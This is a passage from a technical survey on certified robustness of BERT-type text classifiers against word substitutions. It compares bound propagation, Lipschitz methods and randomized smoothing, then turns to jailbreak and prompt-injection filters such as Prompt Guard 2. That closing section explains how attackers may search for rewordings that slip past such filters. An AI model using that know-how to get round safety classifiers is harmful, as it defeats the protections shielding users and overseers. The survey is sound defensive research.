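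Attention by itself does not seem to prevent certification at this size. With standard training and six replacements, linear bounds certified more than a third of the sentences for the transformer and none for the LSTM.

### From one layer to twelve

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) lists the sizes of the text models that earlier researchers had certified. Methods that give a definite proof had handled networks of roughly 100,000 to a million weights. Every transformer on the list with 100 million weights or more was certified with randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold only with high probability.

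Certified training needs bounds that are tight enough at the start to indicate which weights should change. Interval bounds certified only 0.6% of sentences for Xu and colleagues' single layer after standard training. Casadio and colleagues note that in networks with more than about ten layers, these bounds typically certify nothing useful. Very loose bounds can also starve training of information. When an attention head reads two positions, the upper limit on one position's weight is

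p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the most by which its score can exceed the other. Training narrows the scores by following the slope of this limit, which is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.197 when Δ is 1 but about 0.0000001 when Δ is 16, so the signal is more than a million times weaker. Jia and colleagues showed that widening the boxes gradually helps small networks through this stage. Neither they nor Xu and colleagues tried it on a twelve-layer network, so the vanishing signal in BERT is a prediction from the formulas rather than a measurement.

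Training with interval bounds takes less time and memory than training with linear bounds. Xu and colleagues measured both on four image classifiers, using four graphics cards with 44 GB of memory in total. Interval training took about 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and used 1.6 to 2.6 times the memory. With linear bounds added at the output, training took 2.8 to 4.1 times as long and used 2.3 to 4.2 times the memory. These figures depend on a shortcut called loss fusion, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding the margin over each wrong label. Without it, two of the four networks ran out of memory. The shortcut would save little on a task with two labels, because there is only one wrong label.

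If BERT behaved like those image classifiers, interval training would take a few times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, which a developer could easily manage. Computing the tightest linear bounds forwards takes far more memory, because it means storing a coefficient for every pair of an internal number and an input number. In Xu and colleagues' transformer, 32 words with 64 numbers each make 2,048 inputs, so one bound on a layer's output needs about four million coefficients. A BERT input of 128 word pieces has 98,304 numbers, so one bound needs 9.7 billion coefficients. Storing the lower and upper bounds for a single layer would take about 77 GB at 32-bit precision. This estimate assumes that every position can change, but it suggests that tight bounds for BERT don't fit in memory and that only loose ones are practical.

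Word pieces cause a different problem, because interval bounds assume a fixed-length input and a substitute word with an extra piece shifts every later piece. If three earlier words can each add one piece, a later piece can land in any of four positions. The box for one position must then contain vectors from several unrelated words, and it soon becomes too large to be useful. Jia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues avoided this by giving each whole word a single vector.

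Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that tokenizers, which split text into pieces, are a main obstacle to certifying transformers against character edits, but they tested no transformers. A developer could keep the input length constant by excluding substitutes that have a different number of pieces, but the certificate would then cover fewer words. Reserving a fixed number of slots for each word would also keep the length constant, though BERT was not pre-trained on that input format.

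BERT's word vectors come from pre-training, which does not specifically place synonyms close together. Jia and colleagues' small networks relied on a learned layer that rearranged the vectors before IBP built the boxes. A developer could add such a layer to BERT, and ordinary fine-tuning already adjusts the vectors. But BERT's later layers learned to work with the vectors in their original positions. Different words also share word pieces, so moving one piece's vector to shrink one word's box may enlarge another's. It is unknown how much these two problems would matter in practice.

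Certified training might also erase the knowledge that makes BERT useful. Mao and colleagues found that interval training removes cancellation between paths through a network, and an ordinarily pre-trained network probably relies on this cancellation throughout. The labelled data for one task is far smaller than BERT's pre-training text, so it could not restore that knowledge.

In the extreme case, training for tighter certificates produces a model that is easy to certify because it ignores its input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues saw this when they strongly penalized the sensitivity of a small convolutional network on SST-2. Certified accuracy was 55.7% and clean accuracy 56.2%, so the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy was at most half a point. A classifier that gives every sentence the same label also scores 55.7%. No experiment described here measured how much language knowledge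 BERT would lose under such training, but Gupta and Verma have tested a related kind of training on pre-trained transformers for images.

### Limiting sensitivity instead of tracking ranges

Their approach limits how strongly the output can respond to any change in the input. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a network f if, for every input x and every change z,

‖f(x + z) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖z‖

where the double bars measure length. If the correct label's score leads all the others by m, no change shorter than m/(√2 L) can alter the prediction. With a lead of 3 and a constant of 10, the certified radius (again a distance) is 0.21.

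Finding the smallest valid Lipschitz constant for a whole network is NP-hard, so most methods find one for each layer and multiply them. The product can be far larger than the true constant. Suppose an input has two numbers, and one layer doubles the first and halves the second, while the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. As with interval bounds, the error compounds with depth.

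Standard attention scores positions by multiplying queries by keys, and it has no Lipschitz constant when inputs can be arbitrarily large. Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, cite a 2021 proof of this by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih. A simple case shows the reason. Let three positions hold the numbers x, c and −c, with each number serving as its own query, key and value. When x is 0, the output at the first position changes with x at a rate of

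(1 + 2c²) / 3

The rate is 1 when c is 1, 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when c is 100, so no fixed L is large enough. The other two positions pull the average in opposite directions, and the further away they are, the more a small change in the weights moves it. A constant does exist for the inputs BERT can receive, because its vocabulary is finite and its layer normalization limits the size of the vectors, but that constant may be much too large to certify anything.

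Gupta and Verma replaced standard attention with a version that scores positions by the distance between query and key. In the example, the positions at c and −c then receive almost no weight when c is large, so they cannot change the output much. After adapting the pre-trained weights to the new attention, the method works on each layer separately, alternating between shrinking the weights slightly and restoring the layer's original outputs on the training data. A final round of fine-tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy.

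They applied this to 14 vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacker could move an image by a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Weights | Clean, original | Clean, after CertViT | Under attack | Certified | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 5 million | 63.0% | 57.9% | 32.4% | 21.7% | 10.9 |
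| DeiT-T | 5 million | 72.6% | 67.2% | 31.6% | 17.3% | 13.6 |
| ViT-S/16 | 20 million | 74.2% | 69.2% | 51.3% | 0% | 72.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79 million | 78.8% | 73.2% | 59.3% | 0% | 1,720 |
| ViT-L/16 | 278 million | 82.6% | 77.8% | 74.8% | 0% | 1.7 × 10⁹ |

Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 to 7.6 points across the 14 models, so they kept most of what they had learned in pre-training. But only the two smallest models had any certified accuracy, because the formula for the radius requires a much larger lead for the correct label in bigger models. To certify an image at this distance, that lead must be 2.2 for ViT-T/16, 14.6 for ViT-S/16 and more than 340 for ViT-B/16, which is closer to BERT in size. Gupta and Verma could not certify a single image for ViT-L/16, even though it was the hardest to attack. They attribute the failures to their upper limit on the constant, which becomes very loose as networks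 get deeper and larger.

Transformers also did worse than simpler networks under the same procedure. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a convolutional network reached 69.1% certified accuracy, while a six-layer vision transformer reached 33.1%. Gupta and Verma tested no text models. For text, a certificate of this kind would also need a radius large enough to cover the vectors of the permitted substitutes.

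### Counting edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the idea to text by measuring changes in single-character edits. If each edit can change the margin by at most G, a margin of m certifies the text against m/G edits, rounded down. Their method, LipsLev, divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which keeps G at or below 1. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network, and the certificate also covers edits that change the text's length.

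The networks had one convolutional layer and took individual characters as input. The table shows, for each dataset, the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. The fake-news figures come from only 50 texts.

| Dataset | Clean | One edit: under attack | One edit: certified | Two edits: under attack | Two edits: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
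| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The attack found almost everything the exhaustive check did, so nearly all of the 23.4-point gap on AG News at one edit comes from the proof failing to certify inputs that are in fact robust. LipsLev is much faster, however, taking about a hundredth of a second for a certificate, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check.

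The limit on sensitivity also made the classifiers much less accurate. On held-out SST-2 sentences, networks of the same design scored between 86% and 89% without the limit and between 63% and 67% with it. Since networks with a single convolutional layer lost over 20 points, a model with twelve transformer layers would probably do poorly too, although pre-training might help. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not certify BERT or any other transformer. They cite tokenizers and the lack of a Lipschitz constant for attention as obstacles.

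### Growth bounds and BERT

Bouri and Saoud's Growth Bound Matrix is a table of slope limits. S-GBT, which Bouri and colleagues published in June 2026, extends the method with limits on curvature. Both methods apply to small networks, not BERT, and neither paper reports a true certified accuracy.

In their BERT experiments, Bouri and Saoud froze all twelve layers and trained only the smaller network that took BERT's vectors as input. An attacker's substitution passes through BERT first, and the matrix does not limit its effect there.

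Even for the recurrent networks, the bounds don't cover a whole text, because both methods compute them only for the last step in each reading direction. These bounds limit how strongly the network responds to the last word read and to the state carried over from earlier words. A certificate for the full review would have to track the effect of every earlier word through all the steps in between.

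Bouri and Saoud also state that the largest entry in their matrix is a Lipschitz constant when changes are measured by their largest coordinate. This is not true in general. For the function x₁ + x₂, both entries are 1, but raising both inputs by 1 raises the output by 2. The correct constant is the largest row total. Using the largest entry could produce false certificates, especially for networks with hundreds of inputs.

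### Certifying a classifier on top of a frozen encoder

Freezing BERT makes one kind of proof easy. Casadio and colleagues used encoders, one of them based on BERT, to turn each sentence into a single vector, then trained a network with only about 10,000 weights to classify the vectors. Because this network is so small, a complete verifier can take any chosen region of vectors and either prove that every vector in it gets the correct label or find one that does not.

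The experiments use two classification tasks where a guarantee would have practical value. The first is recognizing when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, a question that proposed laws would require chatbots to answer truthfully. Its dataset has 6,800 queries. The second is identifying medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice. Its dataset has 2,917 queries.

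The result depends on how the tester draws the regions. A small ball around a sentence's vector is easy to certify, but new sentences with the same meaning rarely fall inside it. A larger ball contains more of them but is harder to certify. Casadio and colleagues found that boxes were easier to certify and contained more of these new sentences. They drew each box around the vectors of a sentence and several variants of it, including typos, changed words and paraphrases. They also rotated the boxes to fit the vectors more closely. Adversarial training inside these boxes helped more than the same training inside balls or adding the variants to the training data.

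A certificate against word substitutions needs two facts. Write E for the encoder, B(x) for the perturbation set and R for the certified region:

1. The small classifier gives the correct label to every vector in R.
2. E(x′) lies in R for every sentence x′ in B(x).

The verifier proves only the first. Proving the second requires bounding the encoder's output over the whole perturbation set, which again means computing bounds through twelve transformer layers. The tester knows that the variants used to draw the box lie inside it, but running the whole model on each of those sentences would give the same assurance without any proof.

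A box drawn around 100 random variants can easily miss others. A new random variant has a 99 in 101 chance of falling within the box's range on any one coordinate, but if the 768 coordinates of a BERT vector varied independently, its chance of falling within all the ranges would be about one in five million. Real coordinates vary together, so the true chance is higher. Casadio and colleagues recommend measuring how many new variants a region contains, though this describes typical variants and an attacker looks for unusual ones.

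The region can also contain sentences that should have a different label. One query in the robot dataset reads "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model asked to rephrase it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the encoder places both sentences in the same certified region, the classifier is guaranteed to give them the same label, which is wrong for the second sentence.

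Jones and colleagues' defence against typos avoids the second of the two requirements because its fixed stage comes before BERT, so the tester can run BERT on every input this stage produces. When a certified classifier comes after BERT, a single synonym can still move the sentence's vector out of the region the proof covers.

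## Certifying a vote over randomly altered sentences

Bound propagation has to follow a sentence through all of BERT's layers. Randomized smoothing avoids this by turning the classifier into a vote. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs BERT on each, and returns the most common label. The certificate then depends on how much an attacker can change the mix of copies. A tester can calculate this without analyzing BERT's internals, including its attention, layer normalization and word pieces.

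Smoothing suits BERT because the sentences that fool it are usually rare among the possible rewordings, as Yang and colleagues' sampling suggests. An attacker needs only one of them to fool ordinary BERT. The smoothed classifier runs BERT on randomly altered copies of the attacker's sentence, and BERT will probably classify most of them correctly.

### How far an attacker can shift the vote

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, makes altered copies of a text by replacing words at random. For each word w, the synonym set S(w) contains the words the attacker may substitute for w. The defender chooses replacements from the sampling list P(w), with equal probability for each word in the list.

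Suppose the attacker replaces w with w′. The defender now draws from P(w′) instead of P(w). The overlap of w is the share of P(w) that also appears in P(w′), for whichever permitted synonym makes that share smallest:

o(w) = min over w′ in S(w) of |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|

The draws are independent, so multiplying the overlaps gives the smallest possible share of copies of the original text X that could also have come from the altered text X′. If the attacker may change R words, the rest of the copies make up at most

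q = 1 − o(w₁) × o(w₂) × … × o(w_R)

where w₁ to w_R are the words with the smallest overlaps. The sampling lists of a word and its synonyms have the same length, so each shared copy is equally likely under both texts and adds the same amount to the vote. Only the remaining share, q, can change. Write g(X, c) for the share of copies of X that BERT gives the label c. In the worst case, the whole of q moves from the correct label y to another label c:

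g(X′, y) ≥ g(X, y) − q

g(X′, c) ≤ g(X, c) + q

The correct label therefore still wins if, for every other label c,

g(X, y) − g(X, c) − 2q > 0

Ye and colleagues prove that nobody can improve these bounds using the vote shares alone, because for some classifier with the same shares on X, the shares would shift by the full amount the bounds allow.

A text has far too many possible copies to run them all, so the defender estimates the shares from n random ones. A lucky sample could make the lead look too large. To allow for this, SAFER subtracts a further

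2 × √[ (ln(1/δ) + ln K) / (2n) ]

where K is the number of labels and δ is the accepted chance of issuing a certificate that the true shares do not justify. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies and a δ of 1%, which gives 0.046 for two labels.

Take an invented review in which three words have overlaps of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, and every other word has an overlap of 1. The product is 0.838, so q is 0.162. If BERT labels 4,650 of the 5,000 copies positive and 350 negative, the calculation is

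0.93 − 0.07 − 2 × 0.162 − 0.046 = 0.49

The result is above zero, so the review gets a certificate. If the review had ten more words with an overlap of 0.95 each, the product would fall to 0.502 and 2q would rise to 0.997. The proof would then fail even if BERT labeled all 5,000 copies correctly.

### SAFER on film reviews

At an overlap of 0.95, a unanimous vote is enough to certify changes to 12 words but not 13. IMDB reviews are usually far longer than that, yet SAFER certifies most of them with every word open to change because of how Ye and colleagues build the sampling lists. They group each word with its synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on until there are no more to add. If the group has at most 100 words, the whole group becomes the sampling list of every word in it. These words then have an overlap of 1, so swapping one for another does not affect the vote. For larger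 groups, each word's list is the 100 members closest to it, and overlaps can fall below 1.

For small groups, this has the same effect as merging the synonyms into one word, since the copies no longer show which member the writer chose. It also shares the drawback that a chain of synonyms can link words with quite different meanings. Ye and colleagues measured this drawback by varying the maximum list length for a convolutional network on IMDB.

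| Maximum list length | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Longer lists overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to clean accuracy, but they also fill the copies with less suitable words.

With the same synonym sets, interval-bound training certified 79.74% of the reviews for a convolutional network, only 1.4 points less than smoothing. Switching to BERT made a bigger difference, raising certified accuracy to 87.35%. Ye and colleagues kept its pre-trained layers fixed and trained only the top layer, using randomly reworded reviews. On Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels, smoothing a smaller network certified only 24.92%, compared with 14.00% for interval-bound training.

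The difference between ordinary BERT's 20.1% under TextFooler and the 87.35% does not measure how much smoothing helped, because the certificate may not cover some of the substitutions that fooled BERT. The certificate's synonym sets require a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between word vectors, while TextFooler normally accepts 0.7, and Ye and colleagues do not report limiting the attack to those sets.

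### The same substitutions for attack and proof

A test is fairer when the attack and the proof allow the same word substitutions. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) used Jia and colleagues' substitution table for both in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, and let every word change. For the attack, they used ASCC's method to search over the vectors of the permitted words, then converted the result back into real words.

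| Classifier | Yelp, under attack | Yelp, certified | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 50.09% | – | 5.68% | – |
| Convolutional network, interval-bound training | 84.45% | 83.81% | 74.80% | 68.60% |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | 91.72% | 90.58% | 78.29% | 76.45% |

On IMDB, ordinary BERT has a robust accuracy of at most 5.68% and SAFER's vote has at least 69.20%, so smoothing gained at least 63 points under the same rules. SAFER's attacked and certified accuracies match to two decimal places on both datasets. That would be a surprising coincidence if they were measured separately, so SAFER's zero gap is less convincing than CISS's gaps of one to two points.

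The share of IMDB reviews that SAFER certified was 18 points lower in this test than in its original one. Zhao and colleagues describe Jia and colleagues' table as more complicated than SAFER's own. Chains of synonyms in Jia and colleagues' table connect thousands of words, so many overlaps probably fall below 1. As Zhao and colleagues increased the randomness to gain robustness, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 96% to 82%. They attribute this drop to sampling lists that connect unrelated words.

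CISS adds random noise to a vector representing the text instead of swapping words. A small convolutional network first turns the text into this vector. Interval bounds give an upper limit on how far any permitted substitution can move the vector, and they stay fairly tight because the network is shallow. CISS then makes many copies of the vector and adds different noise to each. A second small network converts the noisy copies into input for BERT, and each of BERT's answers counts as a vote.

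If BERT gives the correct label on at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, the vote cannot change unless the vector moves further than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The text gets a certificate if the interval bound on the movement is no larger than this radius. Zhao and colleagues set σ to 1, so a share of 0.95 gives a radius of 1.64. Training rewards the system for keeping the movement below the radius.

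The number of copies limits the radius. If the model classifies all 30,000 copies correctly, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9998, which gives a radius of 3.5. With 300 copies and 95% confidence, the radius can't exceed 2.33. Even so, Zhao and colleagues certified 75.25% of IMDB reviews in a test with 300 copies, only 1.2 percentage points less than with 30,000.

CISS uses bound propagation in the shallow part of the network and smoothing in the deep part. Zhao and colleagues also tried interval bounds on BERT itself but report no result because the bounds became too loose to use. BERT in CISS no longer receives the review directly, so the certified system differs more from an ordinary fine-tuned BERT than SAFER does.

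Pre-training also did not produce the highest certified accuracy, since the convolutional network with specially trained word vectors beat CISS on both IMDB and Yelp. Its substitution sets follow Jia and colleagues' table, so the comparison is reasonably fair, though not exact.

### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER and CISS both require the defender to know in advance which synonyms an attacker might use. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that real attackers choose their own words, generate them with BERT, or misspell them. Their method, RanMASK, hides a fixed share of the words at random, and BERT classifies what remains. BERT is well suited to this because its pre-training also hid words at random.

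If a copy hides every word that the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text. For a text of h words with k left visible and d changed, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

These are the only copies on which BERT's answer can change. A certificate that allows for a change on all of them requires p − Δ > 0.5, where p is a lower bound on the share of copies that BERT labels correctly. The formula does not depend on the replacements, so the certificate covers any word or misspelling in those d positions.

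Suppose a 43-word news article has four words left visible and p is 0.95. If the attacker changes five words, Δ is 0.402 and p − Δ is 0.548, which is enough for the proof to hold. With six words changed, Δ is 0.465 and p − Δ is 0.485, so the proof fails.

RanMASK uses a looser condition because some of the copies that show a changed word may already have had the wrong label before the attack, so the attack cannot turn them from right to wrong. Zeng and colleagues write β for the share of these copies that BERT labelled correctly and require only p − βΔ > 0.5. With a β of 0.955, the article also meets the condition at six changed words, where p − βΔ is 0.506.

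The exact value of β depends on which words the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues replace it with the overall share of correct copies, after finding that the two are very close when the changed positions are random. But attackers target the words that matter most, and BERT is more likely to be right when those words are visible, so β will tend to be higher than the estimate.

Using the correct label's vote share as β can produce a false certificate, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ten-word review has one decisive word, and each copy leaves two words visible. BERT is always right in the 20% of copies that show the decisive word, and right 60% of the time in the rest. The correct label therefore gets 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68 of the vote. For one changed word, Δ is 0.2, so RanMASK's condition gives 0.68 − 0.68 × 0.2 = 0.544 and the review passes. But if an attacker replaces the decisive word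 with one that always misleads BERT, the correct label keeps only 0.48 of the vote and loses. Because BERT is right in every copy that shows the decisive word, the true β is 1, which gives 0.68 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.48 and no certificate.

The table gives Zeng and colleagues' results for RoBERTa on 1,000 test texts per dataset. "Words certified" is the largest number of arbitrary word changes for which at least half the texts meet RanMASK's condition, so certified accuracy at that number is at least 50%.

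| Share of words hidden | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, words certified | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | – |

BERT can still identify a news article's topic when 90% of the words are hidden. But the sentiment of a film-review sentence may depend on a single word, and hiding 90% of the words made training impossible. The approximation of β is also least reliable for such sentences.

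A guarantee against changes to five words is useful, but TextFooler changed about nine words, or 22%, in an average AG News text. SAFER instead allows every word to change, but only to listed synonyms. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) leaves SAFER out of its main certified comparison because the two definitions of certified robustness differ.

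Neither kind of certificate covers added or removed words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) uses separate kinds of noise for substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, and reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across tests with BERT and a recurrent network. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random instead of hiding them. Texts of different lengths can then produce identical copies, which lets it certify insertions, deletions and substitutions together. It outperformed RanMASK on four of five datasets.

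*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words from longer texts, which can usually spare more of them. It reports that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, that corresponds to only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by up to several million.

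### Larger language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it also works on models available only through an online service. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) calls it the only potential way to certify large language models, but describes the results of applying it directly as "far from satisfactory". These models were not trained to read texts full of gaps, so the paper has the language model repair each altered copy before classifying it. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* reports that this method achieved higher certified accuracy than RanMASK on both datasets, at every number of altered words tested.

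*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repair step with a faster one and tested the result on ChatGPT-3.5. The system first uses a language model to pick out the most important words and drops the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with synonyms, and groups the copies by meaning. Only the copies in the largest group count towards the vote. The table gives the average number of word changes that each of the three methods certified on shortened texts.

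| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (school maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT took about a seventh as long as self-denoising, mainly because it looks up synonyms instead of generating them with a language model. But its radius is better read as an estimate than as a proof, because it relies on the same approximation as RanMASK and counts changes to the shortened text. An attacker edits the original text, which might change which words are kept when it is shortened.

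Two further steps weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that if all the words the attacker changed are replaced in a copy, the copy will be the same as it was before the attack. This is true when words are replaced with blanks, but a synonym of the attacker's word may differ from a synonym of the original. Discarding the smaller groups also changes the mix of copies counted in the vote, while the formula for Δ describes the mix before that step. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius if it raises the correct label's share of the vote, but they do not bound how an attack could change which copies remain.

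### Whether BERT has an effective certified method

Ye and colleagues describe SAFER as the first method to certify a system as large as BERT with a practically meaningful accuracy. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call smoothing the only certification method that scales to networks of BERT's size. They applied SAFER's bound to search engines by averaging each document's relevance score over random rewordings. Their certificate shows that synonym swaps cannot move a document into the top results from outside them.

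These claims are largely justified. The certified accuracy of 69% to 76% on full film reviews, with every word open to change, shows that a classifier built on BERT can be certified. Exhaustive checks of ordinary BERT on the same kind of text stopped at three changed words.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to individual runs of BERT. If BERT classifies 95% of the altered copies correctly, the vote may be safe against every permitted change, but an attacker can still fool an individual run by submitting one of the other 5%. Smoothing therefore does not change the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy for ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

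The guarantee is also statistical. Ye and colleagues tested on 1,250 IMDB reviews. With a 1% error rate per certificate, a test of that size could include about 12 unjustified certificates on average, which would overstate certified accuracy by at most one percentage point. At the 5% rate of RanMASK and CluCERT, the overstatement could be five points, not counting any error from their approximations.

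Running the classifier introduces a second source of chance, because the certificate describes the vote over all possible copies, but a working system samples only some of them. If the correct label received 50.6% of the votes over all possible copies of an attacked text, it would win the full vote, but a vote over 1,000 sampled copies would pick the wrong label about 35% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' system gives no answer when the leading label is not clearly ahead. This prevents most such errors, but an attacker can still stop the system from answering.

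All these methods multiply the amount of computation.

| Method | Model runs per certificate | Confidence | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 5,000 | 99% | Every word, listed synonyms only |
| RanMASK | 6,000 | 95%, with an approximation | A few words, any replacement |
| CISS | 30,050 | 99.9% | Every word, listed synonyms only |
| CluCERT | 1,000 | 95%, with approximations | A few words of a shortened text |

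Answering without a certificate takes fewer runs of the model. Zeng and colleagues used 100 altered copies per answer when they attacked RanMASK. At that rate, a service that classifies a million texts a day would need 100 million runs. Testing also becomes slower, since an attack that makes 357 queries, TextFooler's average for BERT on AG News, would need 35,700 runs for one article.

Counting votes obstructs the attacker's search in RanMASK, as it does in SAFER. When RanMASK hid only 5% of the words, it could certify its predictions against almost no word changes, yet voting kept 68.6% accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack, compared with 13.2% when scores were summed instead. Zeng and colleagues still expect voting to improve protection in real use.

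Subject to these error rates, the guarantee covers the answers that users receive only if the developer deploys the vote itself, rather than saving computing time with a single run.

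## What a safety evaluation can conclude

Fine-tuned models related to BERT already help protect larger language models from misuse. The evidence developers publish for these models is mostly their accuracy on collections of attacks, from which readers can infer little about worst-case performance.

### Where BERT-type classifiers do safety work

Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, checks text before it reaches a large language model and labels it "benign" or "malicious". It looks for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the model's safety training, and for prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page. Meta made two versions of Prompt Guard 2 by fine-tuning two sizes of DeBERTa, and its product page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes both as BERT models. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues,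 2025) reports that Meta uses the guardrail system that includes Prompt Guard 2 in production. The Hugging Face page for the earlier model, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads.

Other developers have used similar models. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a fine-tuned BERT was the best of several detectors at distinguishing jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. *JavelinGuard* (2025) presents a family of small transformers for the same task.

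Small classifiers seem less suited to general content moderation. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) compares its classifier, which has 184 million weights, with Llama Guard 3, a generative model with eight billion. The small classifier did better on all seven tests of prompt injection and disguised attacks, but Llama Guard 3 did better on five of the six tests of general harm and conversation.

Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives two kinds of evidence. One is the share of English jailbreaks each version detects at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts. The other comes from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI agents, at a threshold that makes the agent 3% less useful.

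| Version | Jailbreaks detected | Attacks prevented in AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 88.7% | 78.4% |

Meta built the jailbreak test from datasets it had not used in training, so the 97.5% is fair evidence about new prompts of a similar kind. But it is closer to clean accuracy than to adversarial accuracy, because nobody searched for rewordings that would fool this particular classifier. Meta warns that attackers may develop such attacks, but publishes neither the classifier's accuracy under them nor a robustness certificate. The larger version's robust accuracy on the test's malicious prompts could therefore be anything from 0% to 97.5%.

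Even the false alarm rate depends heavily on the text. *Semalith v1.4* reports that the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 96% of the harmless requests in one agent benchmark. That figure comes from a competitor and may reflect a different threshold, but it is far above 1%.

Meta argues in the card for the first version that an imperfect filter is still worth having, because the same text must get past both the filter and the model behind it. If a certificate shows that the filter blocks every version of a harmful prompt, the system also blocks every version. But the model may still refuse a version that fools the filter, so the filter's adversarial accuracy is not an upper limit for the system.

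### What each outcome proves

For a single text that the classifier labels correctly when unaltered, a test can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An attack succeeds | The classifier is not robust on this text | How many other texts have the same fault |
| An attack fails | The versions it tried are harmless | Every version it did not try |
| A proof succeeds | No version in the perturbation set changes the label | Every version outside the set |
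| A proof fails | Nothing about robustness | Whether a harmful version exists |

The first row is valid only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. The last row does not apply to an exhaustive check, which fails only when it finds a harmful sentence.

Researchers have often concluded too much from failed attacks. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of defences that appeared to work against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. One team got past 13 published defences by adapting its attack to each.

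A certificate can be mistaken for evidence that an answer is correct. In a test, the evaluator knows the right label, so certified accuracy can count only correct answers. When a filter checks a live message, nobody knows the right label, so a certificate shows only that the answer is stable. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacked input can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. It gives the example of a classifier that labels every input the same way and can certify all its answers, even though they are useless. The paper also warns that an attacker can use certificates to learn where not to search, and recommends showing them only to people with trusted access.

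If 76% of the reviews in a labelled test have a correct, certified answer, then the model will classify about 76% of new reviews from the same source correctly under every permitted change. Cullen and colleagues say that the absence of a certificate may currently be the only reliable, actionable information a certification technique gives. Their warning is fair for live messages but too strong for a labelled test.

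Robust accuracy measured on a test set applies to new messages only if they come from the same source, and this condition is hard to meet when someone is trying to get abuse past a filter. The attacker can choose the message as well as the synonyms, and doesn't have to choose a typical one. Suppose the filter is robust on 75% of abusive messages, and five unrelated messages would serve the attacker equally well. The chance that at least one of them has a version that gets through is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

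### When two models can be ranked

In an invented comparison, an evaluator tests two fine-tuned classifiers on the same 1,000 texts, with the same perturbation set and the same attack.

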